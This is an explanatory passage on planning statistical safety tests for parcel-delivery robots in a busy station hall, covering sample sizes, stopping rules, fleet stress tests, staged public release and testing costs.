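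By the rule of three, 300 crossings without contact would support the same claim, but that test would fail more good robots. A robot with a true contact rate of 0.1% would pass the shorter test 74% of the time and the longer one 92%.

The testers stop immediately if anyone is hurt, and end testing in a band at the second contact. They don't add crossings to make up for a bad result. If they planned 300 crossings with no contacts but allowed 175 more after a single contact, a robot with a 1% contact rate per crossing would pass about 7.5% of the time instead of 5%. They restart the count after any change to the robot that could affect its safety.

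In the fleet stress test, the company brings all 12 robots into the station at night and cuts their connection while one supervisor is on duty. If the supervisor needs two minutes to free each robot, the last one is stuck for 24 minutes. The robots therefore pass only if they clear the exits by themselves within a minute in all 20 runs.

The public release starts with three robots at quiet times. They move up to the next density band after 3,000 crossings in which nobody is injured, including people they didn't touch. Any injury stops the trial. Five contacts within any 475 crossings, or about 1%, send the robots back to the closed hall. Whenever the density goes above 0.8, the robots wait in an alcove, because the company hasn't tested them in crowds that dense.

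| Test | Result needed | What the company could then claim |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | No collisions in 3,000 crossings per band | The robot is ready to meet volunteers |
| Closed hall, one person | At most one contact in 475 crossings | Contact rate below 1% with one briefed adult |
| Closed hall, crowd bands | At most one contact in 475 crossings per band | Contact rate below 1% among volunteers at those densities |
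| Fleet stress test | Exits clear in all 20 runs | Failure rate below about 14% when the connection is lost in an empty hall |
| Public release | No injuries in 3,000 crossings per band | Injury rate below 0.1% per crossing in that band, in this station |

Even the last claim is weak, because at 500 crossings a day, an injury rate of 0.1% would mean one injury every two days. The company therefore also has to show that the robot is too slow and soft to injure anyone badly, and keep counting injuries after the trial. A year without an injury would lower the upper limit on the injury rate to about one in 61,000 crossings.

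The comparison between days with and without robots is also limited. Suppose the test covers 150 days of each kind, and people fall in the hall about twice a week without robots. That would be about 43 falls on the days without robots, and an increase of less than about 40% on the days with them could easily be chance.

### The cost, and when a solo test is enough

If each crossing takes two minutes to run and reset, 475 crossings in each band take about 16 hours per band. The four bands need up to 91 people in total, for about 1,450 volunteer hours. At £20 an hour, that costs about £29,000, plus staff and the hall. The band with one person accounts for only about £320 of this.

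The public trial takes longer. If the hall is dense for one hour a day and the three robots make 20 crossings in that hour, they need 150 days of operation to reach 3,000. They run on only half the days, so the trial takes about ten months.

Tests of AI agents can also become expensive, even though they don't need a hall full of volunteers. The 2026 report by Reid and colleagues notes that each added agent multiplies the number of possible states, and that testers have to repeat every run because the results vary. Companies can save money by adding one party at a time, since two robots or two user accounts are enough to reveal some interaction failures.

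A solo test is enough to measure anything that other parties can't affect, such as the greatest force the robot can exert. It is also usually enough to reject a robot that fails with one person. If the parcel robots used a fenced goods corridor instead of the hall, the company could skip the tests in the three crowd bands, but it would still have to test how the robots behave with one another.
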